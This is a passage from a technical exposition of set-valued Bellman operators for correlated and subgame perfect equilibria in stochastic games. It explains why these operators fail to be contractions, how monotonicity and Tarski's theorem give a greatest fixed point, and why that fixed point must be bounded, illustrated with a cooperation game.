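The third row repeats the bubble from the finite game, since Φ allows a promised value of 9 that no equilibrium can achieve. In the fourth row, V is the inducible value set, and Φ returns it unchanged.

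Lotteries enlarge the update rule's output. Suppose that V contains (0, 0) and (3, 3), and that the principal tosses a fair coin. On heads it recommends that both players cooperate, and on tails it recommends that player 1 cooperate and player 2 defect. Player 1 hears "cooperate" either way. Obeying is worth 3 on heads and −1 on tails, while defecting is worth 2 on heads and 0 on tails. Both average 1, so player 1 has no reason to disobey.

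Player 2 obeys on heads, since 3 is more than 2. On tails, player 2 gets 2 by defecting as recommended, but could cooperate instead and keep the partnership going. If the principal then promised 3, disobeying would be worth 1 + 2 = 3, and player 2 would prefer it, so the principal must promise 0 instead. Since joint cooperation leads to an onward value of 3 if the principal recommended it and 0 if it did not, w has to depend on the recommendations as well as the actions. The coin toss gives the value vector (1, 5/2), which lies off the line between (0, 0) and (3, 3).

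### Why the inducible value set is a fixed point

The claim V* = Φ(V*) has two halves. To show that every inducible value is in Φ(V*), cut an equilibrium after its first step. Suppose that a correlated equilibrium π delivers v from s. Let μ be the distribution that π uses in the first step, and let w(**a**, **c**, s′) be the value vector that π gives from s′ after the principal has recommended **a** and the players have played **c**. These choices meet all three conditions:

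- The Bellman equation holds because a discounted total is the first reward plus γ times the total from the next step on.
- The incentive constraint holds because π deters every deviation plan, including the plan to play d now and obey afterwards.
- The onward values lie in V* because the rest of a correlated equilibrium, after any first step, is itself a correlated equilibrium.

The last point would fail if equilibrium ruled out profitable deviations only along the expected path of play. The rest of π after a deviation might then not be an equilibrium, and its value could lie outside V*.

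For the other half, let v be any element of Φ(V*)(s), with its μ and w. Each w(**a**, **c**, s′) is in V*(s′), so some correlated equilibrium delivers it from s′. The principal draws its first recommendation **a** from μ. After the players take actions **c** and the state becomes s′, the principal follows the equilibrium that delivers w(**a**, **c**, s′). By the Bellman equation, the combined policy delivers v.

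We still need to check that no agent gains by disobeying. After the first step, the principal follows one of the glued equilibria, so no agent gains by disobeying from then on. An agent who disobeys in the first step therefore gets at most the onward value wᵢ(**a**, **a**′, s′) afterwards, even if it disobeys again. It can do no better than disobey once and then obey, and the incentive constraint in Φ ensures that this gains it nothing. The combined policy is therefore a correlated equilibrium, so v is in V*(s).

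### Why single-step deviations suffice

The gluing argument relies on complete equilibria that already exist behind the first step. A principal could also build a policy by splitting promises step after step, without end. Checking such a policy requires a more general result, the one-shot deviation principle: if no agent can gain by disobeying in a single step after any history, then no agent can gain from any deviation plan. Prokopovych and Smith prove it for repeated games with private recommendations, and their argument carries over to stochastic games:

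1. Suppose that no single-step deviation gains anything, but some longer plan gains an amount η > 0.
2. Cut the plan off after K steps, so that the agent obeys from then on. Because of discounting, this changes the agent's total by less than η if K is large enough, so the shortened plan still gains.
3. In the last of these K steps, the plan amounts to a single-step deviation. The agent therefore loses nothing by obeying in that step too, and a plan of K − 1 steps still gains.
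4. Repeat this until no disobedience is left. The agent would then gain by obeying instead of obeying, which is impossible.

In the cooperation game, rewards range from −1 to 2, so what happens after the first K steps can change a player's total by at most 9 · (2/3)^K. For K = 12 this is about 0.07, so a plan that gains 0.1 must still gain something if the player stops disobeying after 12 steps.

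The second step of the proof depends on discounting. Without it, an agent might gain by disobeying forever but not by disobeying for any finite number of periods.

### Public signals

Economists used a map of this kind well before computer scientists did. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed it in papers of 1986 and 1990 for repeated games in which the players observe only a public signal, not each other's actions. The signal might be a market price that depends partly on how much each firm produces and partly on chance. The version in Levin's *Repeated Games II* (2006) has no principal. The players choose their actions independently, and the onward value w(y) depends only on the signal y. Levin compares these onward values to the rewards and punishments in an employment contract, but no court enforces them, so they must be equilibrium payoffs of the game that follows.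 The proof that the equilibrium set is a fixed point again cuts strategies after the first period and glues such pieces together.

Hidden actions make cooperation more expensive. Take the payoffs of the cooperation game, but let play continue forever. Suppose that the signal is good with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.2 if one defects and 0.1 if both do. A defector gains 1 today and makes a good signal less likely by 0.7. Cooperation therefore requires

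(2/3) · 0.7 · (w(good) − w(bad)) ≥ 1

so the gap between the two promises must be at least 15/7, or about 2.14. With observed actions, a gap of 3/2 was enough.

The players also carry out punishments when nobody has defected, because one signal in ten is bad even if both cooperate. In this example, Levin's formulas, converted from averages per step to totals, give two values that support each other, 18/7 (about 2.57) and 3/7. The players cooperate when the promised value is 18/7 and defect when it is 3/7. After a good signal the next promise is 18/7, and after a bad one it is 3/7. The higher value would be 3 if the players could see each other's actions.

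### From subgame perfect to correlated equilibrium

The map also works for subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every history. *Multi-Robot Negotiation* (Murray and Gordon, 2006) applied it to stochastic games with public lotteries. For each state and joint action, the algorithm adds the reward to the discounted future values, then discards every vector that gives some player less than they could get by deviating. The new value set is the convex hull of the remaining vectors (all their weighted averages), because the players can choose among them by public lottery.

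Since everyone sees the draw, each joint action must satisfy the incentive constraints by itself. In the crossing example, the algorithm would discard "both yield", which the drivers obey only when the draw is private.

Murray and Gordon's algorithm uses a punishment equilibrium for each player that the user supplies in advance, instead of taking punishments from V. The result depends on how harsh these punishments are. In the partnership that never ends, permanent defection makes deviating from cooperation worth 2, so cooperation remains possible. Another equilibrium of that game, one round of defection followed by permanent cooperation, is worth 2 to each player. If this were the only punishment available, deviating would be worth 2 + (2/3) · 2 = 10/3. The two players can never both get more than 3, so the algorithm would eventually exclude joint cooperation.

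In *Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, Kitti (2016) characterises the equilibrium payoffs as the largest fixed point of a set-valued map. The characterisation uses the fact that a policy is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium exactly when the players can support it by threatening each deviator with the equilibrium that is worst for that player.

Prokopovych and Smith introduced a map for correlated equilibrium in 2004, but only for repeated games. Their onward values depend on the actions played and not on the recommendations, which can leave gaps in the set of equilibrium payoffs. In the partnership that never ends, now with a discount factor of 1/2, permanent cooperation gives (2, 2). If player 2 alone defects in the first step and both then cooperate forever, the payoffs are (0, 3). Both vectors are equilibrium payoffs, but Prokopovych and Smith prove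 that no point strictly between them is.

Suppose a coin toss selects one of the two equilibria. After player 2 alone defects, the principal should promise (2, 2) if it recommended that outcome and a punishment if it did not. If the promise cannot depend on the recommendation, it must be (2, 2) in both cases. Player 2 then gets 3 by defecting when told to cooperate, but only 2 by obeying. Gan and Majumdar's onward values can differ between the two cases.

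The version of Φ for correlated equilibria in stochastic games comes from Murray and Gordon's 2007 technical report, *Finding Correlated Equilibria in General Sum Stochastic Games*. Mac Dermed and Isbell write in *Solving Stochastic Games* that the report gave an exact solution for subgame perfect correlated equilibria with credible threats. Gan and Majumdar use a similar fixed-point characterisation and credit the report with one of the proofs they rely on.

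Later work varied the second condition and the punishments. Mac Dermed and Isbell replace the incentive constraint with a filter of the user's choice, which must be monotone and return closed, convex sets. This excludes Nash equilibrium, whose payoffs need not form a convex set. MacDermed, Narayan and colleagues, in *Quick Polytope Approximation of all Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, compute the punishments once at the start. Each punishment is the payoff the other players can hold a deviator to if punishing is their only aim. They acknowledge that the resulting equilibria may not be subgame perfect. In Solan's example, this rule would allow player 2's threat to choose (0, −2).

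### A cost limit instead of incentives

In a subprocess-constrained MDP there is nobody to persuade, so Gan and Mandal drop the incentive constraint and limit the cost instead. The Bellman equation stays the same, except that the onward value w(a, s′) depends only on the agent's action and the next state. The second condition becomes

v₂ ≤ θ(s)

where v₂ is the expected cost in v. In the three-state example with γ = 2/3, the Bellman equation turns each pair (x, x) at s₃ into (2x/3, 2x/3) one step earlier. The threshold at s₁ then removes everything except (0, 0). The threshold at s₂ removes nothing, so the set there contains every pair from (0, 0) to (2/3, 2/3).

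Gan and Mandal's setting has no deviations to punish, so they require w(a, s′) to lie in V(s′) only if the agent takes action a with positive probability and can then reach s′. The map therefore still works when some states have no policy that respects the cost limits. The set of achievable values at such a state is empty, and the agent must avoid every action that could lead there, but other states may still have achievable values.

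## Why the contraction argument fails

Value iteration converges because the Bellman operator brings any two guesses closer together. Φ works on guesses that are sets, so to check whether it does the same we need a distance between sets. The usual choice is the Hausdorff distance. Write dist(x, Y) for the distance from a point x to the nearest point of a set Y, where the distance between two value vectors is the largest difference in any player's payoff. Then

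d_H(X, Y) = max { the largest dist(x, Y) for x in X, the largest dist(y, X) for y in Y }

The Hausdorff distance must be measured in both directions, from each set to the other. Every point of {0} also lies in {0, 3}, but the point 3 is at distance 3 from the nearest point of {0}, so the two sets are 3 apart. Value-set iteration keeps one set per state, and Sleet and Yeltekin (2015), in *On the Computation of Value Correspondences for Dynamic Games*, use the largest Hausdorff distance across states.

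Banach's theorem requires a complete metric space, and the nonempty compact sets form one under the Hausdorff distance. A set of lists of real numbers is compact when it is closed and bounded. The distance can fail for sets that are empty or not compact. The empty set has no nearest point, and the interval from 0 to 1 has distance 0 from the same interval without its endpoints, although the two sets differ.

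Φ is not a contraction, and the cooperation game with g = 2 is a counterexample. If Φ mapped nonempty compact sets to nonempty compact sets and shrank every distance by at least the factor γ, it would have exactly one nonempty compact fixed point, and iteration would converge to it from any start at a known speed. In the cooperation game with γ = 2/3, any start within 9 of the fixed point would come within 0.01 of it in 17 rounds. The stopping test for MDPs would also apply.

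### Two fixed points

With the value set of the ended game fixed at {0}, the update for the running partnership is

Φ(V) = {0} ∪ { 1 + 2w/3 : w in V, w ≥ 3/2 }

The inducible value set {0, 3} is a fixed point. So is {0}, because a promise of 0 is too small to support cooperation. The update therefore leaves the two sets 3 apart, whereas a contraction would have brought them closer.

A different metric would not help. The two sets are different, so they are a positive distance apart under any metric, and Φ leaves that distance unchanged. Gan and Majumdar use the same pair of values to illustrate the practical problem that an iteration starting from (0, 0) alone stays there forever, although (3, 3) is inducible.

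### A jump at the threshold

One might hope to avoid this problem by considering only sets that contain every inducible value. That rules out {0}, but Φ has a second defect. Compare the sets {1.5} and {1.5 − η}, where η is a small positive number:

- Φ({1.5}) = {0, 2}, because a promise of 1.5 is just enough for cooperation.
- Φ({1.5 − η}) = {0}, because the smaller promise is not.

The inputs are η apart, but the outputs are 2 apart however small η is, so Φ is not continuous and cannot be a contraction. Adding the inducible values 0 and 3 to both inputs does not remove the jump, because the outputs are then {0, 2, 3} and {0, 3}, which are 1 apart.

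The jump occurs only when the promise falls below the threshold. A promise of 1.5 + η gives {0, 2 + 2η/3}, which is close to {0, 2}. The jump is one-sided because the incentive constraint uses "at least", which lets a player who is exactly indifferent obey.

A small change in the available punishments can also cause a jump. In the partnership that never ends, cooperation requires the value promised for obeying to exceed the value promised for defecting by at least 3/2. If V contains 0 and 1.5, the gap is just large enough. If the lower value rises from 0 to a small η > 0, the principal can no longer get both players to cooperate, and an outcome worth 2 to each player is lost.

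### Lotteries do not help

The sets in these examples consist of isolated points. Public lotteries fill the gaps between them, because the update then returns the convex hull of the set it would otherwise return, as in Sleet and Yeltekin's version of the map.

In the cooperation game, let V be the interval [0, 1.5]. The only promise that supports cooperation is 1.5, which makes cooperation worth 2. Defection is worth 0, and a lottery between the two can deliver any value from 0 to 2, so the new set is [0, 2]. If V is instead [0, 1.5 − η], no promise supports cooperation, so only defection is possible and the new set is {0}. Two intervals that differ by η again map to sets that are 2 apart. There are still two fixed points, now {0} and [0, 3].

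Private recommendations, which Gan and Majumdar's map allows, make no difference here. Let V contain the value vectors (x, x) for all x from 0 to 1.5 − η. Suppose that the principal recommends joint cooperation with probability p, and that player 1 cooperate while player 2 defects with probability q. If player 1 hears "cooperate" and obeys, the partnership continues in the first case and player 1 loses 1 in the second. Defecting would give 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. With a promise of w after joint cooperation, player 1 therefore obeys only if

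p · (1 + 2w/3) − q ≥ 2p, or equivalently p · (2w/3 − 1) ≥ q

Since w is less than 3/2, the left side of the second inequality is negative unless p = 0. Both p and q must therefore be 0. The same argument for player 2 rules out recommending that player 2 cooperate alone, so only joint defection remains and Φ returns {(0, 0)}. If η = 0, the principal can recommend joint cooperation with any probability p and joint defection otherwise, which gives every vector on the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2).

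### Without incentive constraints, the set update is a contraction

The contraction argument still works for sets if we remove the incentive constraint from Φ, so that the players do whatever the principal recommends. Gan and Majumdar point out that the problem then becomes a multi-objective MDP, in which a single decision-maker collects several kinds of reward. The resulting map, Ψ, maps nonempty compact sets to nonempty compact sets and shrinks the Hausdorff distance between them by at least the factor γ.

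To prove the second claim, let U and V be two assignments at distance d. Take any v in Ψ(U)(s), with its distribution μ over recommendations and its onward values w(**a**, s′). Each onward value lies in U(s′), so some point of V(s′) is within d of it. Replace each w(**a**, s′) by such a point w̃(**a**, s′) and keep μ as it is. The new choices are allowed under V and deliver a value ṽ in Ψ(V)(s), with

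v − ṽ = γ · Σ μ(**a**) · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, **a**) · [ w(**a**, s′) − w̃(**a**, s′) ]

The right side is γ times an average of differences that are at most d for each player, so v is within γd of Ψ(V)(s). Swapping U and V gives the other direction, which proves the claim.

For example, in the cooperation game with pure recommendations, applying Ψ to {(0, 0)} and to {(3, 3)} gives two sets that both contain (0, 0), (−1, 2) and (2, −1), the payoffs from the three ways of ending play. The first set also contains (1, 1), and the second also contains (3, 3). The point of the first set nearest to (3, 3) is (1, 1), so the distance between the sets has fallen from 3 to 2, by exactly the factor 2/3. Iteration from either start converges to the set of all payoffs that obedient players could get. That set includes (2, −1), although player 2 would never accept it in equilibrium.

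With the incentive constraint in place, the proof fails at the step where it replaces the onward values. A promise of 1.5 supports cooperation, but the nearest promise in {1.5 − η} does not, so the proof cannot keep the same μ. The replacement moves each side of the constraint by at most γd, so it violates the constraint by at most 2γd. But because the constraint is exact, even a tiny violation rules out the whole option.

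### Cost limits

Gan and Mandal's cost limits have the same effect, even though they involve no other players. In their three-state example, the threshold at s₁ is 0. If the only available reward-cost pair at s₃ is (0, 0), the update gives {(0, 0)} at s₁. If the pair is (η, η), the cost exceeds the threshold and the update gives the empty set, whose Hausdorff distance from {(0, 0)} is undefined.

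A cost limit can also increase distances without any jump. Suppose that the only action at a state s has no reward or cost and leads to s′, that γ = 2/3 and that the threshold at s is 0.1. Let V(s′) be the line segment from (0, 0) to (3, 0.3). Discounting turns it into the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0.2), and the threshold cuts off the upper half, so the best remaining reward is 1. If the far end of V(s′) is raised to (3, 0.33), the discounted segment ends at (2, 0.22) and the best remaining reward falls to about 0.91. The inputs are 0.03 apart but the outputs are about 0.09 apart, because the segment rises so slowly that a small change in cost moves the cut-off point a long way.

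### A set-based Bellman operator that does converge

*Bounding fixed points of set-based Bellman operator and Nash equilibria* (Li, Adjé and colleagues, 2021) proves a contraction theorem for a different operator on sets. The setting is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, known transition probabilities and uncertain costs. The agent knows only that the table of costs C belongs to a nonempty compact set 𝒞. For each fixed C, the agent minimises its expected discounted cost, so the Bellman operator f_C has a minimum in place of the maximum.

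The sets in Li and colleagues' work contain value functions, with one number per state, while the sets in Φ contain value vectors, with one number per player. Their set-based operator F takes a set of value functions, applies f_C to each member for every C in 𝒞, and returns the closure of the results. Li and colleagues proved that F maps nonempty compact sets to nonempty compact sets and multiplies the Hausdorff distance between any two such sets by at most γ. The proof pairs each f_C(v) with f_C(v′) for the same C, where v′ is the value function in the other set nearest to v. By Banach's theorem, F has exactly one nonempty compact fixed point, and iteration converges to it from any nonempty compact set.

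One example has a single state, two actions and γ = 0.9. The lower of the two action costs is either 0 or 1, depending on C. If the costs never change, the state's value is 0 or 10. If they can change at every step, value iteration may never converge to a single value, but its iterates always approach the fixed set of F, the interval [0, 10].

Li and colleagues apply the theorem to games in which player 1 alone controls the transitions, and they consider stationary policies. Player 2 then affects player 1 only through the costs. If 𝒞 is compact and contains every cost table that player 1 could face in a Nash equilibrium, the fixed set of F contains all of player 1's equilibrium value functions. The easiest 𝒞 to construct allows each cost to vary between its lowest and highest values over player 2's actions.

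The result is an outer bound that can be very loose. In the partnership that never ends, neither player affects the state, so the theorem applies with rewards in place of costs. Player 1 always does better in the current step by defecting, and gets between 0 and 2 depending on player 2's behaviour. The fixed set is therefore [0, 6], where 6 is the value of defecting forever against a partner who always cooperates, but the only stationary Nash equilibrium gives player 1 a value of 0. A smaller 𝒞, with only the rewards that player 1 faces when player 2 defects, would give the exact answer, but choosing it requires knowing the equilibrium in advance.

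F can combine any cost table in 𝒞 with any value function in the current set, whether or not player 2 wants to behave in the way that produces those costs. This makes F a contraction, but it also makes the bound loose. Φ, by contrast, can combine joint cooperation only with promises of at least 3/2. *Set-based Value Operators for Non-stationary and Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Adjé and colleagues, 2022) extends the theorem to uncertain transition probabilities and to other operators that are contractions for each fixed choice of parameters, but it still requires that the permitted parameters not depend on the values.

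### What is lost

Without a contraction, a fixed point may not be the full set of achievable values. An algorithm that searches for any set with Φ(V) = V could return {0} in the cooperation game and miss the values that cooperation achieves. Gan and Mandal mention an even less useful fixed point of their map, the empty set at every state.

The limit also depends on the starting point. If the iteration starts from a single value w of at least 1.5 in the cooperation game, the next set is {0, 1 + 2w/3}, and the larger value approaches 3 as the iteration continues. From any w below 1.5, the iteration reaches {0} after one round and stays there. Starting at 1.5 and starting at 1.4999 therefore lead to limits that are 3 apart.

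From some starting sets, the iteration never converges. Suppose that the partnership alternates between two states, A and B, with the same payoffs in each, and moves to the other state whenever both players cooperate. Each state's new set then depends only on the other state's old one. Start with {0, 3} at A and {0} at B. After one update, A has {0}, because B's old set contained no value high enough to sustain cooperation, while B has {0, 3}. The next update swaps the sets back, and the cycle repeats forever. Public lotteries do not stop the cycle, since Φ then swaps [0, 3] and {0} in the same way.

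The general rate of convergence is also lost, and so is the stopping test. For an MDP, a small change in one round guarantees that the answer is near. But Φ leaves the set {0} unchanged, even though {0} is 3 away from {0, 3}. Even when the iteration starts from a set large enough to contain every equilibrium payoff, a small change does not by itself bound the remaining error. Karabegovic (2024), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring*, starts from such a set and stops when its area changes by less than a chosen tolerance, but acknowledges that the result is only an upper bound on the set of equilibrium payoffs.

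Area is also a weaker measure than the Hausdorff distance. A triangular spike 1 unit long and 0.005 wide at its base has an area of 0.0025. A set could lose the whole spike in one round and still pass an area test with a tolerance of 0.005, the value Karabegovic uses for a prisoner's dilemma.

Sleet and Yeltekin bound the error without using a convergence rate. They compute one approximation that contains the equilibrium value set and another that lies inside it. The error of each is at most the distance between them, however slowly the iteration converges.

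## Monotonicity and the greatest fixed point

Unlike the Bellman operator, Φ is not a contraction, but both are monotone. Enlarging Φ's input sets therefore never removes a value from its output sets. Monotonicity guarantees a greatest fixed point, which contains every other fixed point within a chosen range of sets. If that range is bounded, discounting ensures that the greatest fixed point is V*, the inducible value set.

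### Why Φ is monotone

For two assignments V and V′ of value sets to states, write V ⊆ V′ if V(s) ⊆ V′(s) for every state s. We claim that V ⊆ V′ implies Φ(V) ⊆ Φ(V′).

Take any v in Φ(V)(s), with the distribution μ and onward values w that deliver it. The Bellman equation and the incentive constraint involve only μ, w, the rewards, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so they still hold when V′ replaces V. The only other condition is that each w(**a**, **c**, s′) lies in V′(s′), which it does because it lies in V(s′) and V′(s′) contains V(s′). Therefore v is in Φ(V′)(s).

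The proof works because V only supplies the onward values from which the principal chooses, so enlarging V removes no choices. Gan and Mandal's map is monotone for the same reason. Its cost limit compares v with a fixed number, θ(s), so the limit does not depend on what else V contains.

Adding a higher value to V(s′) need not give an agent a reason to disobey, because the principal also chooses the onward value that follows a deviation and can leave the new value unused.

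### Rules that break monotonicity

Suppose instead that the principal always had to promise the best value in V, perhaps because the players would renegotiate anything worse. In the cooperation game with g = 2 and γ = 2/3, the set {2} would still yield {0, 7/3}, because 2 is the only promise available. But {2, 3} would yield {0, 3}. Adding 3 to the input removes 7/3 from the output, so this rule is not monotone.

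This can remove values that the iteration needs. Starting from all numbers between −6 and 6, the rule uses 6 as the promised value and returns {0, 5}. It discards 3 in the first round, although 3 is inducible.

Under an even worse rule, the principal would promise the average of the values in V. The set {3} yields {0, 3}, so 3 can support itself. But {0, 3} has average 3/2 and yields {0, 2}, whose average of 1 is too small for cooperation. The only fixed point of this rule is {0}. A value can therefore support itself without belonging to any fixed point, which is impossible for a monotone map.

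Monotonicity is otherwise a weak property. It relates the images of two sets only when one set contains the other, so it implies nothing about the images of {1.5} and {1.5 − η} under Φ, which are 2 apart. A monotone operator can also have several fixed points.

### Complete lattices and Tarski's theorem

Suppose that no reward exceeds R in absolute value, and let B be the box of all value vectors whose entries lie between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ). No policy can give a player a total outside this range, so V* lies in B at every state. Φ also maps subsets of B to subsets of B, because a reward of at most R plus a discounted promise from the box comes to at most

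R + γ · R/(1 − γ) = R/(1 − γ)

In the cooperation game, where no reward exceeds 2 in absolute value, B is the interval from −6 to 6.

Assignments of subsets of B to states are ordered by ⊆ at each state. This order is only partial, since neither of the sets {0} and {3} contains the other. A partially ordered collection is a complete lattice if every family of its members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The assignments form a complete lattice because the union at each state gives the least upper bound and the intersection at each state gives the greatest lower bound. The largest assignment gives every state the set B, and the smallest gives every state the empty set.

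The lattice has to include the empty set, because {0} and {3} have no other lower bound. The lattice argument alone therefore cannot prove that the greatest fixed point is nonempty.

Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved that the fixed points of any monotone map from a complete lattice to itself form a nonempty complete lattice under the same order. The map therefore has a greatest and a least fixed point. Bronisław Knaster had published the special case for lattices of sets in 1928 (PlanetMath, *Tarski-Knaster theorem*), and that case is enough for Φ.

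In the cooperation game, the fixed points within the box are {0} and {0, 3}. A game with two separate partnerships, in states A and B, would have four fixed points, because each state could have either set. The greatest fixed point allows cooperation in both states. Two of the others allow it in only one state, and neither of these contains the other.

The theorem requires a complete lattice. On the whole numbers, the map that adds 1 is monotone but has no fixed point, because the whole numbers have no upper bound. Tarski asked whether every incomplete lattice has a monotone map without a fixed point, and Davis (1955), in *A Characterization of Complete Lattices*, proved that it does.

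### Building the greatest fixed point

The part of the theorem about the greatest fixed point has a short proof. An assignment W is self-generating if W ⊆ Φ(W), meaning the principal can deliver every value in W with onward values from W itself. Every fixed point is self-generating, but a self-generating assignment need not be a fixed point, because Φ(W) may contain values outside W. Let U be the union of all self-generating assignments within the box.

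1. Each self-generating W satisfies W ⊆ U, so monotonicity gives Φ(W) ⊆ Φ(U). Since W ⊆ Φ(W), it follows that W ⊆ Φ(U).
2. This holds for every such W, so it holds for their union: U ⊆ Φ(U). The union is therefore self-generating too.
3. Applying Φ to both sides gives Φ(U) ⊆ Φ(Φ(U)), so Φ(U) is also self-generating. It lies in the box, so it is one of the sets that make up the union, and Φ(U) ⊆ U.
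4. The two inclusions together give U = Φ(U). Since every fixed point within the box is self-generating, U contains them all.

In the cooperation game, the self-generating sets within the box are the empty set, {0}, {3} and {0, 3}, and their union is {0, 3}. The set {3} is self-generating because a promise of 3 supports cooperation worth 3. It is not a fixed point, because Φ adds the value of joint defection.

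The proof shows that U exists but doesn't give a practical way to compute it, because there may be infinitely many self-generating sets. Finding the greatest fixed point is in general harder than finding some fixed point, as Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) show in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*.

### Why the box is needed

Tarski's theorem still applies when unbounded sets are allowed, because the collection of all sets of value vectors is a complete lattice and Φ is monotone on it. But the greatest fixed point in this larger lattice is not V*.

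If γ > 0, the greatest fixed point V assigns every possible value vector to every state. To deliver any vector v from state s, the principal recommends some joint action **a** and promises (v − r(s, **a**))/γ for the next step. It threatens any agent who disobeys with a loss large enough to ensure obedience. Since V contains every vector, it contains all these promises and threats, even unrealistic ones.

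The cooperation game has a less extreme example, in which the value of the ended game stays at 0. Consider the unbounded set

{0} ∪ { 3 + (3/2)^k : k is any integer }

Every nonzero number in the set is greater than 3, so every such promise supports cooperation. Φ turns 3 + (3/2)^k into 1 + (2/3) · [3 + (3/2)^k] = 3 + (3/2)^(k−1), which shifts the list by one place. The set is therefore a fixed point, although V* is only {0, 3}.

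Take k = 0, which gives the value 4. The principal recommends cooperation, which gives the players 1 today, and promises them 4.5 tomorrow, for a total of 1 + (2/3) · 4.5 = 4. To keep that promise, it gives them another 1 and promises 5.25, then 6.375, and so on. The players actually get 1 at every step, which is worth 3 in total. The missing 1 is always postponed. It grows by a factor of 3/2 at each step, which offsets the discount factor of 2/3, so its present value stays at 1.

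Endless postponement can also make the principal recommend something that is not an equilibrium. If g = 4, a player gains more from defecting than from cooperating forever, and only promises of at least 4.5 support cooperation. The set containing 0 and the numbers 3 + (3/2)^k for k = 0, 1, 2, ... is still a fixed point. It again includes the value 4, which the principal would try to deliver by recommending cooperation forever. But the players would get only 3 by obeying, and each could get 4 by defecting at once.

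Values below 3 cannot be postponed in this way. With g = 2, a value of 2 requires a promise of 1.5, which in turn requires a promise of 0.75, too small to support cooperation. Therefore, only promises that are too generous cause the problem.

The published statements differ on whether the fixed point must be bounded. Lemma 4 of Gan and Majumdar states that every fixed point of Φ lies within V*, with no boundedness condition. The examples above show that this is not true as stated. Lemma 7 of Gan and Mandal, the corresponding result for cost limits, begins "If V is bounded", and they call their set of achievable values the greatest *bounded* fixed point. Levin's version for repeated games, like Gan and Majumdar's lemma, omits the condition, and it fails for the same reason when W contains every payoff vector.

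The omission does not affect Gan and Majumdar's algorithm, which starts from a box that contains every possible payoff, so every set it computes is bounded. Their proof also implicitly relies on boundedness when it limits the effect of everything after step t to γ^t. This limit is valid for promises inside the box, but not for promises that grow as fast as discounting shrinks them.

The box may be larger than necessary, but one that is much too small can exclude achievable values. If an algorithm for the cooperation game discarded every value above 2, it would exclude the value of permanent cooperation, and the greatest fixed point among the remaining values would be {0}.

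### From a bounded self-generating set to an equilibrium

Let W be any bounded self-generating assignment. Every value in W is inducible. The proof constructs an equilibrium that delivers a given v in W(s).

Since W ⊆ Φ(W), some μ and w deliver v from s, with every onward value in W. The principal draws its recommendation **a** from μ. Once the players have taken actions **c** and the state has become s′, the principal takes w(**a**, **c**, s′) as its new target. This target is in W(s′), so the principal can split it in the same way and continue forever. The resulting policy π assigns a target v(h) to every history h. It remains to show that π delivers its targets and that no agent gains by disobeying.

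Let V^π(h) be the value vector that π actually gives after history h if everyone obeys from then on. Both V^π(h) and v(h) equal the expected reward in the current step plus γ times the expected value of their counterparts one step later. The rewards are the same, so they cancel when we subtract:

V^π(h) − v(h) = γ · E[ V^π(h′) − v(h′) | h ]

where h′ is the history one step later. The error after h is therefore γ times an average of the errors one step later. Suppose that no entry of any vector in W exceeds M in absolute value. No actual value exceeds R/(1 − γ), so no error can exceed R/(1 − γ) + M. Repeating the step T times gives

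‖V^π(h) − v(h)‖ ≤ γ^T · ( R/(1 − γ) + M )

The left side does not depend on T, and the right side goes to 0 as T grows, so the error is 0. With R = 2, M = 6 and γ = 2/3, the bound is 12 · (2/3)^T, which is below 0.004 after 20 steps.

The argument fails for the unbounded set because its error grows from 1 to 3/2, 9/4 and so on, so no bound M exists. The proof would still work without boundedness if the targets grew more slowly than (1/γ)^t.

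Discounting matters as much as the bound. *Fixpoint Theory* (Baldan, Eggert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example without discounting in which a random process moves between states and may eventually stop. Two of the states lead only to each other, so the process never stops once it reaches them. Yet assigning both a stopping probability of 1 satisfies the equations, which require only that these two probabilities be equal. The probabilities are bounded, but nothing makes the error shrink from one step to the next.

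Since every target equals the value that π delivers, the incentive constraint in Φ means that, after any history, no agent gains by disobeying for a single step. By the one-shot deviation principle, no agent gains from any longer deviation either. The policy π is therefore a correlated equilibrium, and v is inducible. With cost limits, the last step is simpler because each target is within the threshold at its state, so the actual expected cost is too.

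Gan and Majumdar credit this result to Murray and Gordon and prove a more general version in a different way. Their proof, simplified here by leaving out approximation errors, uses a game that ends after t steps and gives each player the current target as a final payoff. Backward induction shows that π is an equilibrium of this finite game and achieves v exactly. As t grows, the difference between the finite and infinite games vanishes. The final payoff has the same role as in the repaired cooperation game, where a payoff of 3 after the last step restored cooperation.

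V* is a bounded fixed point and contains every bounded self-generating set, so it is the greatest fixed point within the box and equals the union U from the proof of Tarski's theorem. This argument identifies the greatest fixed point directly, so proving that Φ has one in the box does not require Tarski's theorem. Gan and Mandal describe their own argument as "inspired by" the theorem. They need monotonicity mainly to find V* by iteration.

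### Proving that a value is or is not inducible

A self-generating set can serve as a short proof that its values are inducible. In the partnership that never ends, let W = {(0, 0), (3, 3)}. Joint defection supports itself, and the threat of (0, 0) supports permanent cooperation, so W is self-generating. Both vectors are therefore inducible, and proving this doesn't require examining infinitely many histories. Levin does this check with average payoffs per step and finds that it works for every discount factor of at least 1/2.

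This W is not a fixed point, since Φ(W) contains values outside W. For instance, the principal can recommend that player 1 defect and player 2 cooperate, and then promise (3, 3) if they obey and (0, 0) otherwise. Player 1 gets 2 + (2/3) · 3 = 4, and player 2 gets −1 + 2 = 1. Player 2 obeys because defecting would give 0. The vector (4, 1) is therefore inducible but not in W.

The values 18/7 and 3/7 from the partnership with a noisy signal also form a self-generating set. For the signal probabilities in that example, Levin's condition requires a discount factor of at least 2/3, and the example uses exactly 2/3. If the players were any less patient, the corresponding pair would not be self-generating.

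Proving that a value is *not* inducible is harder, because even if one set fails to support it, another might. Baldan and colleagues describe the same imbalance for greatest fixed points in general. One self-generating set shows that something lies below the greatest fixed point, but there is no equally simple way to show that something lies above it.

Since Φ is monotone and V* lies in the box B, V* = Φ(V*) ⊆ Φ(B), and repeating the step gives V* ⊆ Φ(Φ(B)). In the cooperation game, Φ(B) consists of 0 and all numbers from 2 to 5, and Φ(Φ(B)) consists of 0 and all numbers from 7/3 to 13/3. Two rounds are enough to prove that 5 is not inducible.

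### Playing the policy with only the current target in memory

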